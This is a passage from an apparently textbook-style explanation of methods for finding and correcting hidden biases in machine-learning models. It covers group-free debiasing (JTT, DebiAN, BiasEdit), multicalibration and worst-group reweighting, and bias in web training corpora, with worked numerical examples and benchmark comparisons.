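Learning from Failure, or LfF, makes the same assumption but trains its two networks at the same time. The first gives extra weight to records it already fits well, which strengthens its reliance on easy patterns. The second gives extra weight to records the first fits poorly. EIIL, described in the previous section, searches for the way of grouping the records that makes the relationship between its first model's predictions and the labels differ most between groups.

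The assumption fails when a genuine feature is also easy to learn, as the previous section showed. For example, a lending model may quickly learn that people who defaulted before tend to default again. JTT would give extra weight to past defaulters who repaid, and so weaken a pattern that the lender has good reason to use.

Wrong labels cause a different failure. Suppose that the background matches the bird in 99% of 10,000 images, and that 2% of the images, chosen at random, have the wrong label. A first network that looks only at the background disagrees with the label on 98 correctly labelled images, where the bird is on an unusual background, and on 198 mislabelled images, where the bird is on its usual background. Two thirds of JTT's list would therefore be labelling errors, and the second network would train hardest on those. At the same rate of labelling errors, their share of the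 list grows as bias-conflicting records become rarer.

### Rare groups sit apart in a network's features

Some methods look for groups in a trained network's internal features. GEORGE, an early example, clusters the records of each class and treats the clusters as groups. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, which compares each record with the class centroids (the average features of the records in each class).

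Suppose there are two features. The first is the background, which is 2 for water and −2 for land, and the second is the bird, which is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. If 95% of each kind of bird are on their usual background, the centroids are (1.8, 1) for waterbirds and (−1.8, −1) for landbirds.

1. Find the records that lie closer to another class's centroid than to their own. A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 from the waterbird centroid and 4.0 from the landbird centroid, so the method puts it in the minority group.
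2. Average the features of each class's majority and minority separately, then take the midpoint. For waterbirds, the midpoint of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), which contains no information about the background.
3. Learn one adjustment for all the classes that moves each record's features towards its class's midpoint. In the example, it sets the background feature to zero and leaves the bird feature alone.
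4. Retrain the final classifier on the adjusted features, drawing equally from the majority and the minority.

The method relies on the spurious feature being stronger than the genuine one. If water and land had the values 1 and −1 instead, a waterbird on land would be slightly closer to its own centroid, and the method would find no minority. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss weaker biases. They also tested the reverse task on CelebA, in which the network recognises gender and hair colour is the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, but average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%.

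Mislabelled records may do less harm here than in JTT. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" is at (−2, −1), so the first step puts it in the waterbird minority. After the adjustment it is at (0, −1), still closer to the landbirds. The method retrains only on minority records that have moved to the correct side, so it leaves this one out. Such records still distort the minority's average in the second step.

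### A second network searches for the bias

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, object that LfF looks for easy records without checking what the classifier has actually learned. Their method, DebiAN, trains a second network, the discoverer, to find groups that the classifier treats differently. The two take turns:

1. Take images with the same correct label, such as pictures of women shown to a gender classifier.
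2. The discoverer assigns each image to one of two groups. It sees only the image.
3. Compare the classifier's average confidence in the correct answer between the groups. The discoverer trains to widen this gap, with a penalty for making the groups very unequal in size.
4. The classifier trains with up to double weight on the group where it is less confident.

Suppose the classifier's confidence on four images is 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. Grouping the first two together and the last two together gives averages of 0.925 and 0.45, and the gap of 0.475 is the widest that any even split can produce. For groups of any fixed size, sorting the images by confidence and splitting the list gives the widest gap. A flexible enough discoverer would therefore separate easy images from hard ones, whether the difficulty comes from a bias, a blurred picture or a wrong label.

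The discoverer found recognisable patterns. The gender classifier was less confident about women when less of their hair was visible, even if the hair was long. A scene classifier did worse on bedrooms with twin-size beds and on outdoor restaurants. Whether these patterns are biases or just reflect less typical examples depends on what the classifier is for.

DebiAN also has a built-in fairness criterion. It looks for differences in the true positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies. It calculates this rate from the recorded labels, so a hiring model that perfectly reproduced prejudiced decisions would show no gap. JTT, LfF and *Let Samples Speak* also treat the recorded labels as correct. They were designed for spurious features and cannot be relied on to correct discriminatory labels.

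*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) applies a related idea to text by attaching a small detector to every layer of a language model. Each detector predicts whether the model will classify a text correctly. The detectors have no access to the correct labels, so Yin and colleagues reason that a confident prediction indicates a superficial shortcut. They mark texts that get confident predictions as biased, along with texts the model misclassifies. Adversarial training, described earlier, then discourages the model from encoding the difference between marked and unmarked texts.

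They tested this on the kind of tweets Elazar and Goldberg had used, with dialect standing in for race. With the language model BERT, the typical gap in true positive rates between dialects fell from 24.3 points to 13.7, while accuracy fell only from 77.1% to 76.6%. A method that did receive the race labels reduced the gap to 14.0 points, but its accuracy was 73.9%. On short biographies, the gap between women and men fell from 13.5 points to 10.1.

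The results are more convincing than the explanation for them. Yin and colleagues take the detectors' accuracy, above 79% before adversarial training, as a sign that the model relied on shortcuts. But a detector that always guessed "correct" would be right about 77% of the time on the test tweets, because the model classified that share of them correctly.

### Putting the bias into words or pictures

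The methods so far return groups or weights, which a person may find hard to interpret. Two methods from 2026 return something that a person can inspect. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, use existing AI models to describe the training images and then to edit them:

1. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, lists keywords for each image. The method discards the name of the class itself.
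2. For each class, it keeps the keywords that make the class more likely.
3. Of these, it chooses the one with the highest mutual information with the class. This is the measure that the medical auditing tool G-AUDIT calls utility.
4. An image editor changes the chosen attribute, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. It also changes the class while keeping the attribute, for example by turning a young woman into an old one.
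5. A new classifier trains on the original and edited images together.

The third step is meant to exclude rare coincidences. Suppose that half of 1,000 images show waterbirds. If "snow" appears in only one image, of a waterbird, the keyword passes the second step but carries only 0.001 bits of information about the class. If "water" appears with 450 of the waterbirds and 50 of the landbirds, it carries 0.53 bits. On Waterbirds, the method chose "water" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds.

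BiasEdit can work even when the training data contain no bias-conflicting images. In one of its benchmarks, every young person is a woman and every old person is a man, so the same pictures could train a classifier of age or of gender, and nothing in them shows which is intended. BiasEdit identifies age as the target from the class names, "young" and "old", which its image editor can interpret because it was pretrained on other data. The names and the pretrained models add information that the impossibility theorem in the previous section assumes is missing, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

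When every training image followed the pattern, a model with standard training correctly classified 21.7% of the bias-conflicting Waterbirds test images. BiasEdit raised this to 58.3% but lowered accuracy on the bias-aligned images from 95.1% to 91.5%.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the most informative keyword is spurious. If the vision-language model had listed "webbed feet", this keyword could have scored highest, and the editor would have removed a real sign of a waterbird. The third step also has no minimum score, so the method will nearly always report a bias, even in an unbiased dataset.

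In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) examine a trained network without retraining it. Their method requires new images with class labels, including some that the network misclassifies.

1. For each class, cut the images that the network assigns to it into small patches, and record the network's internal features for each patch.
2. Find ten "concepts", which are patterns of features that add up to approximately reproduce every patch. The method only adds concepts and never subtracts them, which tends to give each one a recognisable meaning, such as open water.
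3. For each misclassified image, calculate the small change in internal features that would most quickly correct the mistake. This is the gradient probe.
4. Check which concepts the change switches on or off.
5. Give each concept a score and remove the high-scoring ones from the features whenever the network classifies a new image.

If a network misses a waterbird, the bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably the water. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, water in the picture probably caused the error. A bias concept should therefore switch on when the probe corrects a missed waterbird and off when it corrects a landbird mistaken for one. The score is the average of the two net rates. A concept that the probe switches on for 80% of missed waterbirds and off for 60% of the mistaken landbirds scores 0.7. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55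 as a bias.

On Waterbirds, the discovered concepts showed vegetation and open water, and removing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of concepts at random gave 43.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the concepts, which included lips, eye make-up and hair texture, were harder to interpret. One showed long blond hair, so removing it may also remove information about hair colour, which the network needs.

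The method can also raise false alarms. On coloured digits, it flagged between one and two concepts on average in networks that had not learned the bias. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on which images the researchers used for the probe. Worst-group accuracy also fell in networks that did rely on colour, probably because the features for colour and shape overlapped.

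### Several shortcuts at once

A method that finds one shortcut can push a network towards relying on another. Li, Hoogs and Xu tested this with handwritten digits on a background whose left and right halves had different colours. In training, the left colour matched the digit 99% of the time and the right colour 95% of the time. The table shows accuracy on test images, grouped by whether each colour matches the digit.

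| Misleading colours | Standard training | LfF | EIIL | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| Right only | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Both | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Average | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

With standard training, the network relied mostly on the left colour. LfF removed that dependence almost completely, but the network then relied on the right colour, and its average accuracy was lower than with standard training. LfF's first network had learned only the left colour, so the second was trained with extra weight on images where the left colour didn't match the digit. In most of those images the right colour still matched, which made it an easy substitute.

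Li, Xu and colleagues named this problem in the title of their 2023 paper, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. It is serious for anyone who tests for a single bias. Someone who tested only the left colour would have judged LfF a success.

DebiAN did better because its discoverer keeps checking the classifier as it changes, so it can find the second shortcut after the first has weakened. Even so, its accuracy was only 16% when both colours were misleading, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten digits.

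Seo and colleagues planted two biases in CelebA by making the smiling people in the training data mostly young women and the others mostly older men. BiasEdit raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4%, compared with 51.1% for LfF. It used the top two keywords for each class, which matched the number of planted biases, but someone with a new dataset would not know how many to use.

### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

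The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy, with the figure for standard training from the same comparison in brackets. "Last-layer retraining" is the method described earlier, which retrains only the final layer, using data with balanced groups.

| Method | Group labels | Retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | None | Whole network | Not tested | 43.3% (37.9%) |
| EIIL | None | Whole network | Not tested | 46.1% (37.9%) |
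| DebiAN | None | Whole network | Not tested | 52.9% (37.9%) |
| Gradient probes | To check the score threshold | None | 63.8% (45.9%) | 53.8% (43.4%) |
| *Let Samples Speak* | None reported | Adjustment and final layer | 91.1% (72.6%) | 84.3% (47.2%) |
| JTT | For validation | Whole network | 86.7% (72.6%) | 81.1% (47.2%) |
| Last-layer retraining | For validation | Final layer | 92.9% (72.6%) | 88.3% (47.2%) |
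| Group DRO | For training and validation | Whole network | 91.4% (72.6%) | 88.9% (47.2%) |

The first three rows come from Li, Hoogs and Xu, the fourth from Vitry and colleagues, and the rest from the comparison in *Let Samples Speak*.

The rows are not directly comparable. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 45.9% in one comparison and 72.6% in another, a gap of almost 27 points, which is larger than any gain in the Waterbirds column. Vitry and colleagues used a smaller network on Waterbirds than the one in the other comparison. On CelebA, they selected training images so that gender and hair colour matched 95% of the time. They also left the network's parameters unchanged, a restriction that applies to none of the other methods. Their method suits someone who cannot retrain a finished model, but retraining with some group labels can produce much higher scores.

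Small differences on CelebA mean little, because the test set has 180 blond men and a score near 50% on that group has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

The best label-free result is close to what group DRO achieves with every label. *Let Samples Speak* comes within half a point of group DRO on Waterbirds and within five points on CelebA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. Guessing the bias can therefore work very well when the assumption suits the data. On CelebA, however, the gain came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.7%.

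### Where the labels come back

Several methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. JTT doesn't use group labels in training, and *Let Samples Speak* lists it as needing none, but Vitry and colleagues count it as using them because its developers chose its settings on a validation set that had them. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings this way can matter more than the correction method. A validation set with the same bias as the training data favours a network that relies on the bias, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide for choosing them.

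Seo and colleagues measured how much the rule for choosing a saved network affects the score. They trained LfF on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image followed the pattern, and saved the network at several points in training. The version with the best ordinary validation accuracy was right on 39.9% of the bias-conflicting test images. When the version was chosen for its accuracy on those same test images, as in earlier studies, the score was 71.6%. This second rule requires group labels and uses the test answers to choose the network. It can also select a network that is biased the other way. SelecMix, which blends pairs of images, reached 83.7% on bias-conflicting images by this rule, but only 27.9% on bias-aligned ones.

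A method that guesses the bias can also depend on labels less visibly, through the choice of which training runs to report or when to stop. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) switch off the parts of a trained network that depend on a bias. One version guesses the bias labels as JTT does, and it raised accuracy on a balanced CelebA test from 76.5% to 87.5%. But that result is an average over the three best of several training runs, and someone without group labels could not have known which runs were best. In the version that trains with true bias labels, worst-group accuracy on a dataset of online comments was 80.4% when the researchers used validation data to choose when to stop and 67.9% when they took the final network.

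Vitry and colleagues also chose their threshold of 0.55 after checking, with the known backgrounds in Waterbirds and the known colours in the digits, that concepts above it were biased. They then reused the Waterbirds settings unchanged on CelebA, which makes the CelebA result a fairer test.

Some studies avoid the problem. DebiAN's developers chose when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy and applied the same rule to the competing methods, which may be one reason the first three scores on CelebA are so low. Yin and colleagues train for as long as accuracy stays above 98% of its best value.

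### How benchmarks differ from real data

The choice of benchmark gives researchers information about the bias. Waterbirds has one spurious feature, the background, which its makers put there and which is strong and easy to learn. Researchers who develop a method on Waterbirds can discard any assumption that fails to find the background. The assumption they keep suits Waterbirds but may not suit other data.

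Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, describe how such benchmarks differ from real datasets. They use two measures. The magnitude of a bias is how far one value of an attribute, such as a water background, shifts the distribution of labels:

magnitude of value a = KL(P(Y), P(Y | A = a))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The prevalence of bias is the share of records with at least one value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

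In a benchmark with two equally common classes where the background matches the class 95% of the time, each background has a magnitude of 0.83. The prevalence is 1 because every image has one of the two backgrounds. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs where men appear with skateboards more often than women do, and 0.15 in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

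In the hiring example from the start, the firm hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, or 40% overall. By this formula, being a man has a magnitude of 0.020 and being a woman 0.023. Both are below 0.1, so the prevalence is zero, even though a gap of 20 percentage points would worry most employers.

Kuang and colleagues also prove that when an attribute and a label have two values each, both values of the attribute can be strongly biased only if the attribute and the label are about equally common. For example, if 10% of patients have a disease and half of all patients are men, then at most 20% of the men can have it, even if no woman does, so being a man can't strongly predict the disease. Benchmark makers can make these proportions match, but they seldom match in real data.

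They conclude that existing label-free methods depend on high prevalence and fail without it. JTT, for example, looks for a small set of records that break a strong pattern, but in the hiring data the 30 women who got a job and the 50 men who did not make up 40% of the table. A network's mistakes on such data would have many causes, and sex would be hard to pick out among them. Someone who suspected sex discrimination could find the gap by comparing the hiring rates of men and women.

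## Protecting many groups at once instead of naming one

A method that relies on guessing one hidden bias fails when the guess is wrong. A compromise is to define a large set of possible groups, such as every combination of sex, ethnicity and age band, and require the model to perform well on all of them. Nobody then has to know in advance which group the model performs poorly on.

### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

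Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show what can go wrong when an auditor checks one attribute at a time. In their example, half the population is Black and half is white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A model gives positive predictions to Black men and white women, and to nobody else:

| Positive predictions | Men | Women | Both sexes |
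|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, yet it treats the four combinations of race and sex as unequally as possible. This can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 study in which common corrections, including reweighting and adversarial debiasing, often met the requirement for single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations.

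Checking every combination of attributes is hard because there are so many groups. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a group can require "yes" for each attribute, require "no" or leave it open, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities. Excluding the one that leaves everything open, which is the whole population, 59,048 groups remain. If an auditor tests each one at the usual 5% significance level, a perfectly fair model will produce about 2,950 false alarms. A stricter threshold can hold the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but a gap must then be about 2.5 times as large to be flagged.

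Many of these groups are also tiny. If the attributes are independent and each splits the population evenly, a dataset of 10,000 people has about ten members in each group defined by all ten attributes. Ignoring groups smaller than 5% of the population leaves 4,520 groups, each defined by at most four attributes.

No method can protect every subset of people, because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. They therefore protect only groups with a simple description, such as a combination of attributes. The data needed to check these groups grows with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups, which is far larger.

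Computing time is the bigger obstacle. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated group is as hard as fitting a simple rule to noisy labels, a standard learning problem for which they expect no fast method that always works. Ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice, so the researchers use one to find the group with the worst fairness violation, adjust the model, and repeat. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, this approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of those attributes.

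### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, chose a different criterion, calibration, which generally conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. A model is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group of the family at once. For every group S and score v:

|average true probability among members of S with score v − v| ≤ α

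The definition exempts up to a share α of each group, since some scores belong to very few people.

The algorithm is a loop:

1. Start by giving everyone a score of 0.5, or use an existing model's scores.
2. For each group and each narrow band of scores, compare the members' average score with the share of them whose outcome was positive.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance and the band contains enough people, shift those people's scores by the difference.
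4. Repeat until no band in any group needs correcting.

Suppose the four combinations in the table above are loan applicants. Black men and white women repay 80% of the time, and Black women and white men repay 20% of the time. A score of 0.5 for everyone matches the average repayment rate for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. If the family contains only those four groups, and not their combinations, the loop stops immediately and everyone keeps the same score.

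If the family includes combinations, the loop raises Black men with a score of 0.5 to 0.8, because they repay 80% of the time. The men still at 0.5 are all white, and they repay only 20% of the time. The group "men", which had passed, now fails at that score, so the loop lowers those men to 0.2. It then separates the women in the same way.

One correction can thus expose another fault, but the loop cannot run forever, because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Let D be the average squared distance between the two. If a band contains a share β of the population and its average error is δ, shifting its scores by δ gives:

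D before − D after = β × δ²

D starts at 0.25 or less, since no probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, and it cannot fall below zero. If the loop corrects only errors of at least 0.1 in bands with at least 1% of the population, each correction lowers D by at least 0.0001. There can be at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups the family contains. (This assumes exact averages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar bound for averages estimated from a sample.)

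For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. At worst, applying the loop to an existing model raises the average squared distance from the true probabilities by less than 6α, and if the scores change a lot, that distance falls.

The tolerance, α, strongly affects how much data the method needs. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of records required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from the 20 groups that ten attributes define singly to all 59,048 that they define singly or in combination multiplies the number of records by less than four, but halving α multiplies it by about 45.

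### Protecting groups that nobody recorded

Multicalibration can check only groups that the recorded features define. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is about protecting groups when nobody knows who belongs to them. One of its examples is speech recognition, where people with a minority accent may get worse results and stop using the service. The service then collects less data from that group, and its next model may work even worse for them.

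The user supplies one number, the smallest share of the population that a protected group might have. This number limits how far the method can reweight the records, and the method minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting within the limit can produce. Counting only the members of one minority group is one way to reweight the records, and it falls within the limit if the group has at least the minimum share. The group's average loss therefore cannot exceed that highest average loss.

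In practice, training minimises this quantity, where η is a threshold:

average of [max(loss − η, 0)]²

The method ignores records with a loss below the threshold η, and squaring gives the largest losses much more influence. A smaller minimum share raises the threshold.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word of a tweet. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, then used the workers' answers to simulate how the number of users would change over time. The method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority group.

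They consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the groups it in effect protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. They also warn that unusual records with high losses can look like a minority group.

### When the worst-off records are mistakes

Wrong labels produce such records. Suppose a lender has data on 1,000 past applicants. Fifty belong to a minority, and the model gives their true outcome a probability of only 40%. It gives the true outcome of the other 950 a probability of 95%, but 50 of those applicants have the wrong label. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so it is 0.92 for each minority applicant, 0.05 for each of the 900 others with correct labels and 3.00 for each of the 50 with wrong ones.

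The table compares how two changes to the model affect the total over all 1,000 records when η = 0.5. A negative number is an improvement.

| Change | Ordinary loss | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|
| Raise confidence in the minority's true outcomes from 40% to 80% | −35 | −9 |
| Lower confidence in everyone else's true outcomes from 95% to 80% | +85 | −250 |

Standard training would help the minority and leave everyone else's predictions unchanged. The worst-case objective improves far more when the model becomes less confident in 950 correct predictions, because that reduces the penalty on the 50 wrong labels. A sufficiently flexible model could make both changes, but where they conflict, the objective favours reducing the penalty on the wrong labels. Setting the minimum share to the minority's true share, 5%, would make the problem worse, because the threshold would rise above the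 minority's loss and only the mislabelled records would count.

### An adversary that looks for errors

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid this problem by protecting only groups that a simple model could recognise. Their method also trains two models against each other, but the adversary does not guess a protected attribute, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' method. It receives each record's features and label and learns where the main model's losses are high. Records there get more weight:

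weight of record i = 1 + n × fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ)

Here n is the number of records and fᵢ is the adversary's output for record i, which lies between 0 and 1. The main model trains on the weighted records, and the adversary then searches again.

The adversary's complexity, instead of a list of groups, determines which groups can be given more weight. A simple adversary can give more weight to a broad group, such as older people with positive labels, but it cannot pick out errors scattered at random. A more complex one can find narrower groups but may also give more weight to outliers. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used.

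The table gives the lowest AUC among the protected groups, using the same ranking measure as the earlier medical data. None of the models received race or sex as a feature. The last column shows results for a form of reweighting that uses known groups and gives smaller ones more weight.

| Dataset | Standard training | Hashimoto and colleagues' method | Adversarial reweighting | Weighting by known group |
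|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 86.7% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Law school admissions | 79.0% | 68.3% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| COMPAS | 67.4% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 67.9% |

The results given here for Hashimoto and colleagues' method are the better of two sets. Adversarial reweighting brought modest gains on two datasets, and even beat weighting by known group on both. On COMPAS it did slightly worse than standard training.

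Lahoti and colleagues suggest two reasons for the COMPAS result. First, the groups may be harder to recognise in that dataset. A linear model could guess race with only 61% accuracy, compared with 90% on the census data and 94% on the law school data, though these figures partly reflect how large the biggest group is. Second, the labels are noisy, and noise hurts both methods. When the researchers flipped census labels at random and set the minimum group size to 20%, the two methods performed about equally well for women until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which Hashimoto and colleagues' method did much worse.

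Random label flips are easier for the adversary to handle than systematic errors. If managers turned away capable women, the wrong labels would follow a pattern, such as women with strong qualifications marked "not hired". A model that predicted success for these women would have high losses on them. The adversary could detect the pattern and give those records more weight, leading the model to reproduce the managers' prejudice more accurately.

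### Whether well-trained models need multicalibration

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets and about 1,700 times on image and language data. They chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset and measured calibration error in the worst one. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's scores to match observed frequencies without considering groups. Some of their results for worst-group calibration error were:

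| Model and data | Standard training | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Language model, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Neural network, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

For neural networks on tabular data, Hansen and colleagues generally found that multicalibration gave no significant gain over standard training, although they report a noticeable one on a mortgage dataset. Multicalibration helped models with poorly calibrated scores, such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often helped nearly as much. On image and language data, the multicalibration loop reduced the error in five of six cases, from 0.07 to 0.02 in the best case.

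In theory, good models may need no correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the fact that each correction in the loop lowers the loss. If a network is large enough to represent such a correction and training minimises the loss, the network should already include it. Actual training may not fully minimise the loss.

Multicalibration also reduced accuracy somewhat in these experiments, despite the theorem. The loop needs records that the original model has not trained on, so the original model has fewer to learn from. On the mortgage data, the setting with the best worst-group calibration was about 2 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate setting.

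The original multicalibration loop has to re-sort scores into bands at every step, which *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes as a practical difficulty. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids the bands by giving the current score to a set of small decision trees as one more feature. The trees find regions where the scores are wrong, and the method repeats until results on held-out data stop improving. The user lists protected features, such as age and country, but does not have to define the groups. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that engineers there struggled to do so.

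On 11 tabular datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56.1% on average across a large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 1.4% for the original loop. On a short list of groups given to the loop but not to MCGrad, the reductions were 54% and 36%.

Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings about isotonic regression and the loss of accuracy. The disagreement over whether good models need correcting is smaller than it looks, because Tax and colleagues started every test from logistic regression, not a neural network, and several of their datasets were far larger than Hansen and colleagues'. The reduction ranged from 2.8% on about 11,000 medical survey records to 93% on 3.2 million census records.

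MCGrad also beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models in use at Meta. This is good evidence that MCGrad improves predictions in practice, but the comparison measured overall performance, so it does not show whether any protected group benefited.

### What someone still has to choose

These methods replace the choice of one group with broader choices about whom to protect. If a method protects a family of groups, someone has to choose that family, and one built from race and sex offers no guarantee to disabled people. MCGrad's family consists of the regions its trees can describe. By default each tree has at most five leaves, so it can combine at most four conditions. Hashimoto and colleagues' method needs no family, but it protects only groups that meet a minimum size. In the example with ten attributes, a minimum of 5% excludes 54,528 of the 59,048 groups.

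These methods also require a choice of fairness criterion. Kearns and colleagues equalise selection rates or error rates across groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration. The worst-case methods minimise the average loss of the worst-off group, which can leave large gaps between groups.

All of the methods also need trusted labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tests whether weak labels, which give only partial information about the true ones, can replace clean labels for measuring and correcting the scores. In its test on artificial data, the researchers knew how the weak labels arose from the true ones, which an employer with prejudiced hiring records seldom knows.

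Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that multicalibration does not address unfair data. On such data, it can add a bias that the model did not have. In the hiring example from the start, the firm hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Suppose a model ignores sex and gives every applicant a score of 0.4. With men and women in the family of groups, the loop raises the men to 0.5 and lowers the women to 0.3. If the managers turned away 20 capable women, the right score for both sexes was 0.5, so the correction doubled the error in the women's scores from 0.1 to 0.2.

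## Bias in the data that train large models

Most of the methods described so far assume that each record has a label and that the model has one task. Neither is true of a large language model. It learns from hundreds of billions of words of web text by predicting each word from the words before it, so every word serves as a label. Its users later choose its tasks, such as answering legal questions or screening job applicants.

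Bias is harder to specify in training data taken from the web. Web pages seldom record who wrote them, so an auditor has to guess the groups, and how the groups should compare depends on the use. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The test doesn't specify whether the answers should match the jobs that women and men have or the jobs they would have in a fairer world. More than half of the 37 fairness tests for language models that the paper reviews leave this open.

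Researchers can compare a body of text with a model trained on it. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, a collection of 365 million web documents. They asked a model built on T5, a language model trained on C4, to choose between two ethnicities in questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab".

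This gap of 7.5 points shrank to 4.5 in New York Times articles and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. A developer could therefore reduce the gap by choosing sources, but Dodge and colleagues expect that controlling many biases at once this way would be very hard. They also acknowledge that they did not show the gap in the text caused the model's bias.

### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered copies of sentences to the training text. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) uses a list of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and replaces each listed word with its partner. According to *It's All in the Name* (2019), the list had 124 pairs. If 80 sentences in a corpus call a surgeon "he" and 20 call one "she", adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each.

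The method can work well for the words on the list. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), models were better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when a sentence fit a gender stereotype than when it went against one, and the method narrowed that gap.

Changing "queen" to "king" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth makes the sentence false, so the 2018 method leaves a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person. This also preserves any gender imbalance in those sentences. If another 50 sentences introduce the surgeon by name, 40 as James and 10 as Mary, the ratio is still four to one after augmentation. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) describes a later version that also swaps names, pairing them by how common and how strongly gendered they are in US Social Security records.

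Grammar also makes it harder to swap gendered words, because "her" corresponds to "his" in some sentences and "him" in others. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that in more heavily inflected languages, a program must also find and change every other word that refers to the same person. Some swaps produce sentences that are grammatical but absurd, such as one about a man who has hot flushes because of menopause.

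Even a perfect word swap addresses only the attribute it targets. Swapping gendered words leaves ethnic bias in place, and word pairs can't fully capture differences between dialects, which also involve grammar.

### Filtering out offensive text

Developers can also delete unwanted text before training. C4's makers dropped every document that contained a word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without this step and found that the blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents and 21% of the text.

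A model trained on 60 million tweets and census data estimated the dialect of each document. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. The published figures imply that African American English made up about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% afterwards, so it would still be rare if the deleted documents were restored.

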